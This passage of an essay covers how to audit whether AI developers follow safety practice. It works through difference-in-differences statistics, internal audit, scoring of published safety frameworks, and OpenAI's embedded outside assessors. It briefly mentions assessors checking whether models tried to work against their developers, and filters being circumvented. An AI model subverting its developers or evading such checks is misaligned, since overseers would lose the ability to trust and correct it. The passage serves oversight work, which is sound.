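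Launch delays and promotions are usually too few for useful statistics. An auditor could instead find every case in the past two years in which an engineer delayed an important run, read the reasons people gave at the time, and check what happened to that engineer's career. The auditor would probably learn more from reading six cases closely than from calculating a percentage.

The developer also needs old records to find out whether a practice continues after the leader who backed it has left. The FAA normally destroyed its records of rule violations five years after closing a case, although staff at Boeing had been breaking the rule on removals for at least ten years. The NTSB recommended that the agency keep older records and let its inspectors use them. Safety leaders at OpenAI have rarely stayed in the role for two years, so the company should already have logs from before and after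 several departures, unless it has deleted them.

Someone other than the safety leader should collect all these figures. A leader whose bonus depends on the share of completed reviews has a reason to define "completed" generously, even without intending to deceive anyone.

### Separating the leader's effect from everyone else's

Suppose a developer puts a new safety leader in charge of half its training teams and leaves the other half under their existing managers. For each half, an auditor randomly picks 50 runs from the three months before the appointment and 50 from a three-month period afterwards, then decides whether staff reviewed each run properly.

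| Teams | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the new leader | 30 of 50 (60%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 26 points |
| Other teams | 29 of 50 (58%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 14 points |

The leader could truthfully announce that compliance had risen by 26 percentage points. Because the auditor examined only a sample, the real rise may be larger or smaller. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for the difference between two shares is

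standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p* is the share of runs with a proper review in each period and *n* is the number of runs in the sample. Here it is √(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.86 × 0.14/50), or about 8.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of about 9 to 43 points. Compliance in these teams therefore almost certainly improved.

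But it also rose by 14 points in the teams that the leader did not manage. Perhaps the company had released a faster checking tool, or an accident elsewhere had frightened everyone. Either would have affected the leader's teams too, so they would probably have gained about 14 points anyway. The estimate of the leader's effect is therefore the remaining 12 points. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences.

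The 12-point estimate is also much less certain, because it depends on four samples, each of which adds error. The standard error for the other teams' gain is about 9.4 points, and combining the two standard errors gives √(8.5² + 9.4²), or about 12.7. The 95% interval runs from about −13 to 37 points, so the leader may have improved practice a lot, made no difference, or made things slightly worse.

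The sample is too small for this result to show that the leader failed. With the same percentages and about 215 runs in each group and period, the interval would just exclude zero. An auditor might not have time to reread all 860 reviews, but software could check the simpler requirements on every run and leave people a smaller sample to review.

The calculation also assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the leader. If the company gave the new leader its most troubled teams, they might have recovered anyway, and the estimate would be too high. The similar starting points in the example, 60% and 58%, are mildly reassuring, but figures for several earlier periods would be better. If the other teams copied the leader's methods, the estimate would be too low, because the leader would have helped them too. Runs from the same team tend to resemble one another, so 50 runs from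 five teams contain less information than 50 runs from fifty teams, and the interval should be wider still.

Most safety leaders are responsible for the whole company from their first day, so there are no teams outside their responsibility to compare with. Introducing a new rule to some teams before others would allow a comparison, but it would show only the effect of the rule, not of the leader. Boeing's 12-point rise in pride and the 26-point gain both lack a comparison group.

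### Internal audit

A company's internal auditors are best placed to collect these samples. They check whether the company's controls work and report to the board, so the managers whose work they examine cannot suppress their findings. Large banks and listed companies normally have an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how one could work at an AI developer.

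Audits can examine models, the systems around them, or governance. An audit of a model might test whether its filters block dangerous requests, but the result soon goes out of date as people find new ways around the filters. Audits of systems examine controls such as access restrictions and logs, and audits of governance examine release gates and the power to override them. Systems and governance change more slowly than models, and auditing them would reveal more about what a safety leader has achieved.

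The company has to decide whether employees or outsiders should do the audits. Outsiders are more independent than employees, who may worry about their careers, but they pose a greater security risk because the company has to show them its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also warn against relying on one fixed timetable, since major models come out roughly every 110 days. About three would launch between annual audits.

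Boeing's internal auditors repeatedly found the problem with removals, but the company's corrective measures, which the FAA accepted, did not work. An audit team at a frontier developer should therefore test each fix a few months later and tell the board whenever it finds the same problem twice. Auditors can't make directors act, but repeated reports make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know.

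### Graders of published frameworks

Outsiders can still read what a company publishes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

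These grades can show that a policy exists, which is the lowest degree of change, and how much it commits the company to. Many of the frameworks said that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so nobody could later prove that it had broken a commitment. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Comparing grades over time can also show that a company has quietly weakened a promise.

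Stelling and colleagues state clearly that a company's documented commitments may not match what it does. One of their criteria gives credit for having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, and the median score was zero. A similar assessment of Boeing in 2023 would have credited it for its safety officer. A developer would score well for an excellent framework that nobody followed, and badly for a short, vague one even if its engineers were careful.

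California's law may discourage clear promises. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it is not yet clear what would count as a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. Graders who reward specific commitments give the company some reason to resist that advice.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a developer, so they could in principle check practice directly. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire date from 16 November.

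Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If they learn something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, they need a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. They may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to provide one.

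Several researchers complained that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

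Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He knows how such an investigation works in practice, but he has a personal dispute with the company.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October, which would have given METR access close to an employee's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but these details come from the published terms.

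OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had invited credible assessors without being forced to, but did not think the arrangement met Altman's commitment.

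Both sides have a point. The new arrangement improves on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which outside researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The new arrangement lasts four months, which gives people time to read the important parts themselves.

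However, the restrictions matter most for checking whether engineers follow the rules when nobody is watching. An engineer who regularly skips a check is unlikely to appear on a list of approved contacts unless the company doesn't know about it. A colleague who wants to report the skipped checks in confidence would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation. Boeing employees were wary of a reporting system even though it promised them anonymity, which this arrangement does not.

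The assessments also mainly cover models and safeguards rather than the people who build them. Apollo could correctly conclude that a model has not tried to subvert its developers even if engineers were still approving environments without reading them. Its team will see monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and this might be enough to measure the time from warning to action. But nobody has announced that an assessor will measure how often staff complete a required review.

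Assessors could do that without interviewing anyone. OpenAI would need to give them a complete list of training runs with the matching computing records, and let them choose 50 runs at random and read the reviews. The logs should come from before the assessors arrived. One visit would give only a starting figure, so to find out whether practice had changed, the assessors would need to return a year later and draw another 50 runs in the same way, even if OpenAI had appointed a different safety leader by then.
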